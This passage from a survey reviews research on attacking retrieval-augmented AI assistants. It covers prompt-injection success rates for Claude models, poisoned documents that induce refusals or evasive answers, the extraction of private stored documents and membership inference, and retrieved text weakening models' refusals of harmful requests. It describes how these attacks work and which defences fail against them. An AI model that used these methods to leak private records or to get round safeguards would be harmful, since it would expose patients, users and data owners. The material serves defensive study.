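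| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.3% (in 31 of 40 scenarios) | 2.1% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
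| Web browsing | 10 | 2.6% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. They would therefore do little to stop an attacker who can try 200 times and needs to succeed only once. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting and each attempt increases the risk of detection. But in the card, it doesn't mention tuning Shade against the probes, so an attacker who had studied them might do better than 12.8%.

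The coding results also show one safeguard interfering with another. When a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came from the older model, which must have followed the injected instructions in nearly nine out of ten of the requests it answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive injections. Users' risk depends on the combined system's attack success rate, because that is the system they use.

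Among other Claude models, the stronger Shade succeeded on 91% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19% against Sonnet 5 without probes, both with reasoning turned on. With probes, the rates were 18% and 16%, so the safeguard made much more difference to Opus 5, the more vulnerable model. Two models from one developer can evidently differ more than one model does with and without a safeguard, since the two were 72 percentage points apart without probes and adding probes lowered Sonnet 5's rate by only 3.

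Assistants that operate a computer through its screen became much more resistant to these attacks during 2026. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The later test used 14 scenarios, and Fable 5.1 failed in two of them.

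The zero result in the browser test deserves more caution because the attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and nobody adapted them to the safeguards under test. In an earlier trial of Anthropic's browser extension, an adaptive attacker combined several known techniques and succeeded about 1% of the time, which PYMNTS described as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. The Decoder noted that OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

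Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. The model also refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models compared, so resisting an attacker's hidden text and refusing a user's harmful request are separate abilities.

Other developers publish less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared safety documents available in mid-2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score, for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini. None of the tests in Anthropic's card measures how often a search step would retrieve the planted text. The browser test ensures that the model encounters it, so the figures describe the third factor of the risk product.

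### Documents that make a system refuse

Developers train models to decline when evidence is missing or when an answer could do harm. An answer-blocking document supplies a false reason to decline, such as a direct command not to answer or a description of the subject as so dangerous or disputed that refusing seems responsible. The attacker does not have to make the model accept any particular falsehood. Shafran and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single document can be enough, using an attack they called jamming.

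These attacks can affect a narrow or broad range of questions. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks, BadRAG and AIP, that tie planted passages to a natural trigger, such as a subject, so that the retriever ranks them highly only when a question matches it. The heater manufacturer from the earlier example could use such a trigger to block questions that name its faulty model. Staff who tested the assistant with questions about other heaters would see nothing wrong. Other attackers build the trigger into the retriever during training, which requires access that an ordinary contributor of documents does not have. AGGD uses no trigger and searches for a passage that the retriever will return for many unrelated questions. If such a passage also caused refusals, it could disable much of a service, but the operator would probably notice sooner.

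### Fluent answers that settle nothing

Explicit refusals are easy to count, and a sudden rise in them would alert an operator. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a less visible outcome called soft failure, in which the system produces a fluent, relevant but noncommittal answer. A user would probably blame gaps in the documents.

In one example, a user asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The system normally answers Bass Lake, California. With one planted document in the store, it mentioned Bass Lake alongside two other lakes, cited conflicting records at an invented institution, and advised the user to consult several sources. The planted document contained false claims about the records and an injected instruction that responses should reflect the ambiguity.

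The DEJA attack uses a language model both to draft the document and to score how useful the resulting answer is. It then revises the draft for up to ten rounds, usually finishing within a few minutes. The attacker must be able to question a system and see its answers, but needs no access to the model's internals.

The usefulness score runs from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only questions that the system answered with a score of at least 4 before the attack. They counted a score between 2 and 3.5 as a soft failure and anything lower as a hard failure, meaning a refusal or an almost empty answer. They also let the system retrieve one extra text so that the planted document did not push out a genuine one. The table shows results for the small model Llama 2 7B on two of the three question sets.

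| Attack | Natural Questions: soft failure | Natural Questions: hard failure | HotpotQA: soft failure | HotpotQA: hard failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted command | 42% | 30% | 16% | 79% |
| Jamming | 39% | 33% | 27% | 38% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 65% | 6% | 29% | 39% |
| DEJA | 92% | 1% | 80% | 14% |

DEJA, which was designed to produce soft failures, was clearly the best at producing them. If the attacker only wants to deprive users of an answer, both kinds of failure count. By that measure, the planted command spoiled 95% of answers on HotpotQA, against 94% for DEJA. On Natural Questions, DEJA still led clearly, with 93% against about 72% each for the command and jamming. The older methods were designed for different aims, as Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge, so the table does not show them at their best.

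On the third set, FiQA, DEJA caused soft failures on 94% to 98% of the personal finance questions across three small models. Financial questions often call for a cautious answer, which may make evasion easier to induce and harder to notice.

Newer models resisted better. Documents the team developed against Llama 2 7B and gave unchanged to commercial models caused soft failures on 71% of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developing the documents against Claude 3.5 Haiku itself raised its rate only to 58%. With Qwen3 4B, a small open model from 2025, DEJA succeeded on 53% of Natural Questions items. None of these is a leading model of late 2026, so the rate for current leading models is unknown.

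The results also depend on how a language model rates usefulness. The rate on Natural Questions was between 81% and 91% with four different judges, and four graduate students who scored a sample by hand got results close to the automatic ones. However, an answer with a score of 3.5 may still help somebody; the reply about the film, for example, contained the correct lake.

Simple defences had little effect. Rewording the user's question lowered the soft-failure rate from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions. Retrieving ten texts instead of four did not weaken the attack, and with Mistral 7B the rate rose from 86% to 92%. Perplexity distinguished planted from genuine texts barely better than chance on Natural Questions. On the financial questions, the planted texts were more predictable than the genuine ones, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would have removed genuine documents instead.

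The team then tried three defences based on meaning. A citation check, which tests whether the documents support the answer, lowered the soft-failure rate on Natural Questions only from 91% to 86%. An evasive answer passes this check because the planted document supports it. In contrast, the citation rule used by Guo and Wei removed most of the failures caused by visible injected instructions.

SelfRAG, which critiques the texts it retrieves and its own draft answers, appeared to do better, with 67% on Natural Questions, but it replaced some soft failures with hard ones. On HotpotQA, soft failures fell from 82% to 60% while hard failures rose from 4% to 25%, so the total barely changed, though hard failures are easier for an operator to detect. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks its draft by working through further questions, gave the largest real improvement, reducing total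 failures from 91% to 63% on Natural Questions and from 86% to 66% on HotpotQA. The attacker had not adapted to any of the three defenses.

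## Experiments on extracting private documents

An extraction attack needs only questions, whereas poisoning needs a planted document. One part of each question resembles stored passages that the attacker has not yet seen, so that the retriever adds them to the prompt, and the other part asks the generator to repeat the passages it received. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts the information and the command. Suppose someone suspects that a shop's assistant can search internal memos. One message might mention supplier contracts and ask for the source text, and the next might mention staff pay. If the information part fails, the retriever keeps returning the same few passages, and if the command fails, the generator has the memo in its prompt but answers without revealing it.

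### Whose data leaks

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted leaks by where they occur: the original dataset, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer and the user's prompt. The owner's documents pass through the first four, while the prompt contains information from the user. If a patient describes symptoms to a clinic's assistant, for example, those details can later leak from logs, caches or conversation histories, even if the document store contains only public leaflets. The experiments below measure leaks of stored documents, not how safely an operator keeps its users' questions.

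A model can also leak private text that it memorised in training. An operator can't delete this text from the model's parameters the way they can delete a document from the retrieval store. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) treats memorisation as a separate problem and notes that supplying retrieved passages can make a model rely less on what it memorised.

### Three measures and a product

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far in *LeakDojo*. They ran six published attacks on fourteen models, testing six of the models on four document collections and the other eight on one. The collections were SciFact (5,183 scientific documents), NFCorpus (3,633 medical ones), FiQA (57,638 financial ones) and 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron.

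The attacks differ mainly in how they choose questions. TGTB takes them from a fixed set of web text, and GEN-PIDE has a model write questions about the store's general subject. The other four adapt to earlier answers. PoR follows keywords, RAG-Thief continues passages that have already leaked, IKEA moves between related concepts, and DGEA searches for wording whose vector is far from anything it has already obtained.

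Each attack could ask 200 questions, and each question retrieved five passages. An ideal attack would therefore obtain 1,000 different passages. The study's three main measures, under plainer names, are:

retrieval coverage = different passages retrieved ÷ 1,000

triggered leaks = questions whose answer repeats at least one retrieved passage ÷ 200

cumulative leakage = different passages repeated ÷ 1,000

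The software counts a passage as leaked if the longest series of words found in both the passage and the answer, in the same order but with gaps allowed, covers more than half of the passage. The exact cut-off matters little, because a model that complies usually copies whole passages. For o4-mini under PoR on the Enron emails, leakage was 75% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 69% with 0.9.

Cumulative leakage is close to the product of the other two measures:

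cumulative leakage ≈ retrieval coverage × triggered leaks

When TGTB attacked Gemini-3-flash on SciFact, 99.0% of questions triggered a leak and coverage was 37.7%. The product of these two figures is 37.3%, which matches the leakage Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured.

The rule would be exact if every triggered answer repeated all five passages and no passage was retrieved twice. When a model repeats only some of the passages, the product is too high, because one leaked passage is enough to count the question as a success. For IKEA against DeepSeek-V3 on FiQA, the product is 71.8% × 61.1% = 43.9%, but measured leakage was 22.9%. Repeated retrieval can make the product too low, because a passage retrieved several times has several chances to leak. This may be why RAG-Thief obtained 28.4% of the possible passages from o4-mini on the Enron emails, compared with a product of 23.0%.

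To test whether the two parts of an attack work independently, the team combined each attack's questions with each attack's command, using SciFact and the small model Qwen-3-8B. With TGTB's questions, coverage stayed at about 38% whatever the command, while triggered leaks ranged from 40% to 100%. With GEN-PIDE's questions, coverage varied from 19% to 48% depending on the command, possibly because the retriever scored the command along with the question or because the generated questions differed between runs. The product rule is therefore a useful approximation, and halving either factor should roughly halve the leak.

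### How much of the store gets out

These percentages are shares of the 1,000 passages that 200 questions could retrieve, not of the whole store. The highest figure, 88.3% for PoR against Gemini-3-flash on the Enron emails, corresponds to about 880 emails, or 0.15% of the collection. On the much smaller NFCorpus, PoR's 60.5% against o4-mini corresponds to about a sixth of all documents. A large store limits the share an attacker can obtain in a short time, but leaking 880 emails could still do a lot of damage.

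Attackers can extract much more by asking more questions. In a longer run of PoR, apparently on NFCorpus, coverage of the store reached 47% after 1,000 questions and 84% after 6,000, with each extra thousand adding less than the one before. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) attacked five systems with stores of 1,000 documents each and recovered between 68.5% and 96.9% of the documents with 1,000 or 2,000 questions. The systems used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as generators. Such runs are possible only if the operator lets one user, or one group of accounts, ask thousands of unusual questions.

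### Why the same attack succeeds on one model and fails on another

The table shows LeakDojo's results for two attacks on the Enron emails. The second column gives each model's score on IFEval, a test of how reliably a model follows instructions.

| Model | IFEval | PoR: triggered leaks | PoR: cumulative leakage | RAG-Thief: triggered leaks | RAG-Thief: cumulative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
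| Gemini-3-flash | 93% | 100% | 88% | 61% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 88% | 74% | 47% | 28% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87% | 88% | 70% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 99% | 83% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 85% | 59% | 46% | 99% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 12% | 7% | 97% | 64% |

PoR's coverage was between 75% and 89% for all six models, so most of the difference between 88% and 7% leakage comes from whether the model complied with the command. RAG-Thief caused 64% leakage from DeepSeek-V3, a model that an operator would think fairly safe after testing it with PoR alone. If the attacker can choose the best of the six attacks for each model, leakage on the Enron emails ranges only from 64% to 88%.

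Small differences between these figures may be noise. When the team varied the randomness of one model's output, PoR's leakage ranged from 39% to 57% with no steady trend. The study's newest models, Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Does following instructions better cause more leaks?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.578 (p = 0.039) across models between triggered leaks and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The link is plausible because a request to repeat a passage is itself an instruction. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced retrieved text more fully than two small open models when an attack explicitly told them to, which the team attributed to the OpenAI models' greater ability to follow instructions.

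This evidence weakly supports a causal claim. A correlation of 0.578 accounts for about a third of the variation, and with only about a dozen models, the true correlation could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.85. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-8B have almost the same IFEval score, yet TGTB triggered leaks on 85% of the Enron questions with GPT-5.1 and 14% with Qwen-3-8B. RAG-Thief showed the opposite pattern, succeeding most often with three of the four lowest-scoring models in the table.

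Models from different developers also differ in size, age and safety training, any of which could affect both scores. RAG-Thief's result suggests that leakage depends heavily on which wordings a developer has trained a model to refuse. A better test would train copies of one model to follow instructions to different degrees, then attack each copy in the same way. Until someone runs that test, buyers can't use a model's IFEval score to predict whether it will leak private documents.

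LeakDojo also found that leakage rose with faithfulness, a judge model's rating of how well the retrieved passages support an answer. Part of this correlation comes from the summariser used in some of the systems, which extracts only the text relevant to the question before passing it to the generator. With Gemma-3-27B on SciFact, adding the summariser left the generator with less text to copy or to base an answer on, which reduced leakage from 20.2% to 0.9% and faithfulness from 86% to 41%.

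That is a drawback of summarising, but some faithful systems leak little. Without any extra components, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 91% for faithfulness on SciFact and leaked 3.1% of the possible passages, while Gemma-3-27B scored 88% and leaked 13.8%. The summariser slightly increased leakage in a few cases on NFCorpus.

### Which defences act on which factor

Qi and colleagues tested six attacks, some of which differ from LeakDojo's, against four defences. Their main collections were conversations between patients and doctors, the Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. They scored retrieval and copying separately, which shows the stage at which each defence works. The table shows how DGEA performed on a smaller set of Vietnamese medical questions and answers. Coverage here means the number of different passages retrieved divided by the total number retrieved.

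| Defence | Retrieval coverage | Word overlap between answers and retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| Minimum similarity score | 19.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to summarise | 41.0% | 12.9% |

Setting a minimum similarity score, which stops the retriever from returning passages that barely match the question, halved coverage but had no effect on copying. The instruction to summarise greatly reduced copying but left coverage unchanged. An operator can combine both defences, and the product rule suggests their effects should multiply.

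The similarity limit works well against DGEA because its questions are strings of odd words that don't closely resemble any stored passage. On the four main collections, the limit cut DGEA's average coverage from 60.9% to 24.0%. IKEA's questions read like a normal user's and match the stored passages better. Its coverage rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, probably because the limit removed more repeated passages than new ones. With a limit of 0.5 or higher, coverage fell close to zero for nearly all the attacks, but the system also lost many passages that honest users needed.

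DGEA had the highest coverage of the six attacks in this benchmark, but only 5% to 17% in LeakDojo's tests of its six main models. In the benchmark, DGEA worked well when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target and much less well otherwise, which likely explains the difference. Keeping the embedding model secret gives an operator some protection against DGEA, but little against attacks that use natural questions.

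Components meant to improve answers can also affect leakage. LeakDojo's rewriter, which turns one question into several, raised average coverage and made weak attacks more consistent. A reranker changed little, although rerankers stopped many planted falsehoods in Yang and colleagues' tests. A reranker can move a bad passage down the list, but all the passages in an extraction attack are genuine.

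### Filters on questions and answers

An input filter checks each question before the system acts on it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check for signs of data theft and remove suspicious commands. They compared this filter with two ready-made ones from Meta: Prompt Guard 2, which screens for prompt injections, and Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content in general. The table shows cumulative leakage on FiQA with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator.

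| Attack | No filter | Data-theft detector | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 7.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 56.8% |
| PoR | 48.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 48.7% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| IKEA | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 30.8% |

The purpose-built detector stopped almost everything, while Llama Guard had practically no effect. A request to copy a financial text contains nothing harmful, so a filter for harmful content is unlikely to block it. Coşğun and colleagues got a similar result when they applied Llama Guard to both questions and answers. It blocked 1% to 41% of their questions, depending on the system, and they still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of each store.

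LeakDojo's output filter compares each answer with the retrieved passages and blocks it if the wording overlaps too much. With both filters on, leakage was at or near zero in most combinations of three models, four collections and six attacks, and never exceeded 10%. However, the filters were far less effective against altered versions of these standard attacks, so the low figures do not apply to an attacker who adapts.

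IKEA's result in the table also needs caution. The published attack contains no command to copy anything, but LeakDojo added one to compare all six attacks on the same measures, and the filter could detect that command. Qi and colleagues tested the original form, and their input filter, which blocked most of the other attacks' questions, was ineffective against it. Each question on its own looked like a normal request for information, so an operator could recognize the intent only by noticing that one user was working methodically through the whole store.

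### Why copying is easier to detect than paraphrase

The operator has the original passages, so software can check an answer for copying by comparing words. For example, an invented clinic record might read, "Ms Olsen began treatment for alcohol dependence on 4 March." A copied answer contains all ten words in order and scores 100%. The answer "Olsen has been seeing the clinic about her drinking since early March" shares only "Olsen" and "March", so it scores 20%, although it reveals nearly the same information.

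*RAGLeak* (2026) describes a second method, CanaryRAG, which marks the text instead of measuring overlap. This defence inserts random, meaningless strings into the retrieved passages and raises an alarm if one appears in an answer. An ordinary answer is unlikely to contain such a string, so false alarms should be rare. A paraphrase would normally leave the string out too, so the alarm would miss most paraphrased leaks.

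An operator could filter answers by comparing their meaning, rather than their wording, with the retrieved passages, but normal answers also restate those passages. For example, a correct answer to a customer's question about returns is close in meaning to the returns policy page. A filter strict enough to block every paraphrase of a private passage would also block much of the system's useful output. To distinguish leaks from legitimate answers, the filter would need information about who is asking and which facts that person may have. Access control uses this information earlier, by keeping passages out of the prompt unless the user may read them.

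Studies that count only copied words can miss leaks because an answer can reveal a document's contents in different words. Coşğun and colleagues tested RAGCrawler, an attack that collects information from ordinary answers. It recovered at most 1.0% of any store when measured by word overlap, but between 38.4% and 84.1% when measured by how many stored documents the system retrieved while giving it useful answers. The second measure overstates the leak because an answer may use only one of the retrieved documents, or reveal only part of it. The true figure lies between the two. The harm depends on the material, since a paraphrase hurts a publisher that sells the exact text less than it hurts a patient whose diagnosis it reveals.

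Rewriting the stored documents in advance removes their original wording but may leave private information in them. Of the defences Qi and colleagues tried on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, a complete rewrite reduced the similarity in meaning between answers and passages the most, but that similarity still averaged 53%. They estimated that rewriting the Enron emails would take more than ten days and cost about $6,100. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) also found that attackers could still reconstruct sensitive content from paraphrased stores. Its defence gives the generator a few short facts relevant to the question instead of whole passages, which limits how much an answer can reveal, however it is worded.

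### Finding out whether a document is in the store

Membership inference requires even less from the system because the attacker already has the document or a good guess at its text. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers tend to be more accurate and closer in meaning to a document when the system can retrieve it, and the attacker looks for this difference to infer whether the document is in the database.

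To infer whether a document was in the store, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, asked five natural-sounding questions about it and used a second model to check whether the document supported the claims in the answers. For each of three collections of scientific and medical texts, they tested 1,000 documents that were in the store and 1,000 that were not. The attack worked best with the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 and the scientific collection SciDocs, where it identified 90.6% of the stored documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In the weakest of the twelve combinations of model and collection, it identified 31% at the same false-positive rate.

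The team also asked the same questions with retrieval switched off, and the attack did no better than guessing. This shows that the attack's success with retrieval on came from the stored documents, not from the wording of the questions or the model's general knowledge.

How much an attacker learns depends on how many candidates they check. In an invented example, an attacker has drafts of letters about 10,000 people, and an addiction clinic's store contains 100 of those letters. At the best rates above, the attack would find about 91 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the people it flagged would not be in the store. The answer is much more reliable when the attacker checks one person they already suspect is in the store. Few strangers will have the text of a patient's letter, so the most likely attackers are people who know the patient or have seen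 part of the file.

The usual defences had little effect on this attack. The standard measure is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen stored document above one that is not stored; guessing would give 50%. With Phi-4 on the medical collection NFCorpus, this chance was 98.9% without a defence, 97.7% when the system reworded each question and 97.5% with a reranker. Adding noise to the output, a technique based on differential privacy, lowered it to 91.3%.

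Detecting the questions was no easier. GPT-4 caught only about 6% of them when used as an input filter. A second detector flags questions unusually similar to one stored document. It caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless questions, because people who want to know what a document says tend to ask questions that closely resemble it.

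## Experiments with requests for dangerous information

Extraction attacks target the store's private contents, but some users openly ask for information that developers train models to withhold, such as how to build a weapon or run a fraud. In experiments since 2025, adding retrieved documents has often made models less likely to refuse these requests. The studies disagree about how often this happens when the documents are safe, in which case a model that answers only from them should have nothing dangerous to repeat.

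### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models from 2023 and 2024, once without documents and once with five Wikipedia passages. A word-matching retriever chose the passages from a store of 20 million. They instructed the models to use only those passages. Results were nearly the same when the models could also use their own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged each answer.

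The team also checked the passages and counted a set of five as unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
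| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Of all the retrieved sets, 94.7% were safe and 5.3% unsafe. The overall rate for Llama 3 8B with documents is therefore:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Of every 1,000 questions, 947 retrieve safe documents, and about 75 of those get unsafe answers. The other 53 retrieve unsafe documents, and about 17 of those get unsafe answers. Unsafe documents make an unsafe answer four times as likely, but questions that retrieve safe documents are 18 times as common, so they account for 82% of the unsafe answers. If an operator removed every harmful passage, and the affected questions then behaved like the rest, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%. This is a rough estimate because the questions that retrieved harmful passages were mostly about malware and may differ from the others.

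Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the study's 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. The categories include political campaigning and personal financial advice as well as malware and physical harm, so the 9.2% covers answers of very different severity.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that models sometimes turned harmless information to a harmful use. Asked for a speech that misleads the public about climate change, one model used a document on the causes of climate change denial and how to counter it. Models also added material from their training, though they were told to use only the documents. In a guide to escaping the police by car, Llama 3 8B took one point from the documents and supplied most of the others itself.

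The team suspects that safety training does not carry over well to a different kind of task. Developers mostly train models to refuse bare questions, but when the prompt includes documents, the task is to summarise sources. Once a model treats the request as a summarising task, it responds as helpfully as possible. A single document changed some models' behaviour, and adding more usually raised the rate of unsafe answers further.

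Researchers can look for this shift in a model's internal activations. They average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called the refusal direction. The further a new prompt's activations point along it, the stronger the model's tendency to refuse. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses this measure to investigate which parts of an assistant's prompt weaken refusals.

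Gemma 7B appeared to become slightly safer with safe documents because it was bad at using them. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, while no other model refused more than 5%.

Retrieval also made one kind of attack less effective. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can search for a string of text that, when added to a question, stops the model from refusing to answer. Strings that worked on Llama 3 8B without documents mostly failed once documents were in the prompt. Strings developed with documents present worked better, but they were less successful when adding them to the question changed which passages the retriever returned.

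### With and without the answer in the documents

In that study, the search step determined what each model received. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) removed the search step and supplied the documents directly. It used 346 harmful questions on 20 topics, which a language model had written from Wikipedia articles containing the answers. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic but without the answer, and with random articles on harmless subjects.

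The first measure is accuracy, the share of responses that gave the specific information requested. A second language model compared each response with a reference answer, and its verdicts matched those of human raters at least 95% of the time.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
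| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

On average, supplying the answer raised accuracy from 17% to 66%. On-topic documents without the answer lowered it to 12%, probably because the prompt told the models to use only what they had been given.

The second measure is the share of answers that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled unsafe. Across all models and conditions, this share was 17.4%, although about 24% of responses were accurate. Some of the difference came from accounts of historical events and non-violent crimes that the classifiers probably should have flagged. In other cases, the model gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only.

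All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. With on-topic documents that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4's rate of unsafe answers rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen 2.5 7B gave noticeably more unsafe answers than it did without documents. Its accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points, which suggests many of the additional unsafe answers did not contain the specific information requested.

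For example, Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given articles on related weapons, it responded that they lacked the answer, then listed considerations from its own knowledge. When given articles about rivers and garden plants, it responded only that they were unrelated.

Supplying the answer increased unsafe responses most on radiological and chemical weapons, explosives, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Many of these topics require technical detail that a small model may not know, which could explain why the documents made such a difference. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm. Biological weapons followed this pattern only with Qwen, but there were only five questions on that topic.

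### Refusing and failing to find

A model may decline because a request is dangerous, or because it can't find the answer in the documents. Only the first kind of refusal should still protect people if someone later adds a document containing the answer.

In one test, Phi-4 received a question about a particular book's methods of causing fatal accidents. Without documents, it called the subject harmful, refused, and suggested where to seek help. With random documents about gardening, it apologised that the documents did not mention the book. Both responses are safe, but the second gives no reason to think the model would refuse if it had the relevant text.

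Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, and more common still when the documents were random. Missing information therefore partly explains the low rate of unsafe answers with random documents. The sorting agreed with human raters about 85% of the time. It was less reliable than the accuracy check, mainly because the model counted as refusals some responses that contained an apology followed by an answer.

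An operator can check whether a refusal is due to a failed search by testing the system with the dangerous answer present. If it still refuses, the search isn't the cause. Testing the same model on harmless questions also helps, because it exposes cases like Gemma 7B.

### How far the judges agree

The three classifiers in the benchmark often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. The table shows the share of responses each classifier flagged as unsafe.

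| Topic | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but a study of fraud that used only ShieldGemma would find almost no unsafe answers. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser found broadly the same trends with each classifier.

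### Why the studies disagree about safe documents

An and colleagues conclude that a store of safe documents will not prevent unsafe answers, but most models in the newer benchmark did not become less safe when the documents lacked the answer. The questions probably explain part of the difference. The earlier questions included open-ended tasks, such as writing a misleading speech, that a model can complete without any source. The newer benchmark excludes requests to write harmful content and asks for particular facts, so the lack of the right document would easily explain why a model does not answer.

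The two studies also used different standards for documents. In the benchmark, a language model checked that the on-topic articles did not provide even a partial answer. The earlier study found its safe passages by searching for the question's wording, and some may have contained useful fragments. Its single classifier agreed with another only 85% of the time. The studies also had no models in common, so their results could both be correct.

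Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested three of the benchmark's five models in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, which makes their results a useful comparison. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated how far each page opposed or enabled the request. The user gave the assistant a link and asked it to answer from the page. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

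| Model | No page | Page opposing the request | Page enabling the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Average of eight models | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.91 |

Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average score by 25%. In one case, Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after reading a page about evacuation for fire wardens. The page contained no bomb threat, so the model must have drawn on its own knowledge. Masking the words that identified the subject of such pages made the models refuse again. Irrelevant pages had almost no effect, with an average score of 1.72, so length alone cannot explain the result.

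The models differed in the same way as on the benchmark. Safe but relevant text had a large effect on Qwen 2.5 7B and little or none on Gemma 3 12B. The effect on Llama 3.1 8B was also small, but nearly half of its responses were only a command to fetch the page, so its score is hard to interpret.

Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen 2.5. With opposing pages, their scores rose by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four, so the 25% figure depends heavily on one model family. Safe documents can clearly make some models less safe, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o as well as Qwen, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each model.

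### Assistants that run their own searches

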